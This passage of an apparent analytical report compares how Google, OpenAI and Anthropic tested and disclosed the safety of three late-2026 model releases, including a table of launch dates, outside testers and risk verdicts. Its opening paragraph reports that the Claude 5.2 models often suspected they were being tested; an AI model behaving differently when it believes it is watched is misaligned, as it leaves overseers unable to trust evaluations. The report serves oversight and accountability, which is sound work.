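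Some of the improvement may come from the models suspecting that they are being tested. Both 5.2 models voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also gets some evidence beyond formal tests from monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, external tests and the model's internal workings.

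Readers may be unable to repeat tests like these. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some headline results for the earlier models depended on internal methods, large computing budgets or set-ups that customers cannot get. Simula noted that this was common in the industry, and that Anthropic gave more information on model comparisons and contamination (test material in the training data) than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it reviewed.

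### The three releases compared

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside access | 30 September, selected defenders | 17 November, paying users and API customers | Before 9 November for some partners; start date not established |
| Safety report | 13 October, 13 days later | 17 November, the same day | At the public launch or soon after |
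| Checkpoint tested | Not established | Not established | METR had an early version, stronger at AI research |
| Outside testers | External red teams; UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, METR |
| Length of outside tests | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Designated under the June 2026 order? | Not disclosed by the government | Not disclosed by the government | Not disclosed by the government |
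| Developer's verdict | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching three thresholds | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | AI research threshold not met in the card, met in the S-1 a day later |
| Users with the fewest safeguards | Fairwind defenders | Daybreak Red group | Organisations approved for Mythos |

Each company defines its own levels, so the verdicts can't be used to rank the models by danger. OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement and Google's finding of no significant acceleration are judgments about different things. The most important missing information is how long the outside tests lasted, because without it nobody can compare any of these releases with the 20-day standard.

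### What a publication date cannot prove

OpenAI's same-day card shows that it had finished enough work to write a report by the launch, but not that the testing was adequate. OpenAI could have published the card just as promptly if every outside tester had received the model for only three days. Prompt publication also doesn't explain why Sequitur Research and OpenAI got such different results in biology. Fable 5.2's card was "same-day" only for people who got the model at the public launch.

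Argon's 13-day delay does not prove that Google had not tested it. Google said on 30 September that red teams had already tested its safeguards, and the company is unlikely to have planned, run and written up 217 pages of work on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control in the nine working days that followed. Some tests may still have finished after the defenders got access, as some may have for Gemini 2.5 Pro during the 22 days before its first card.
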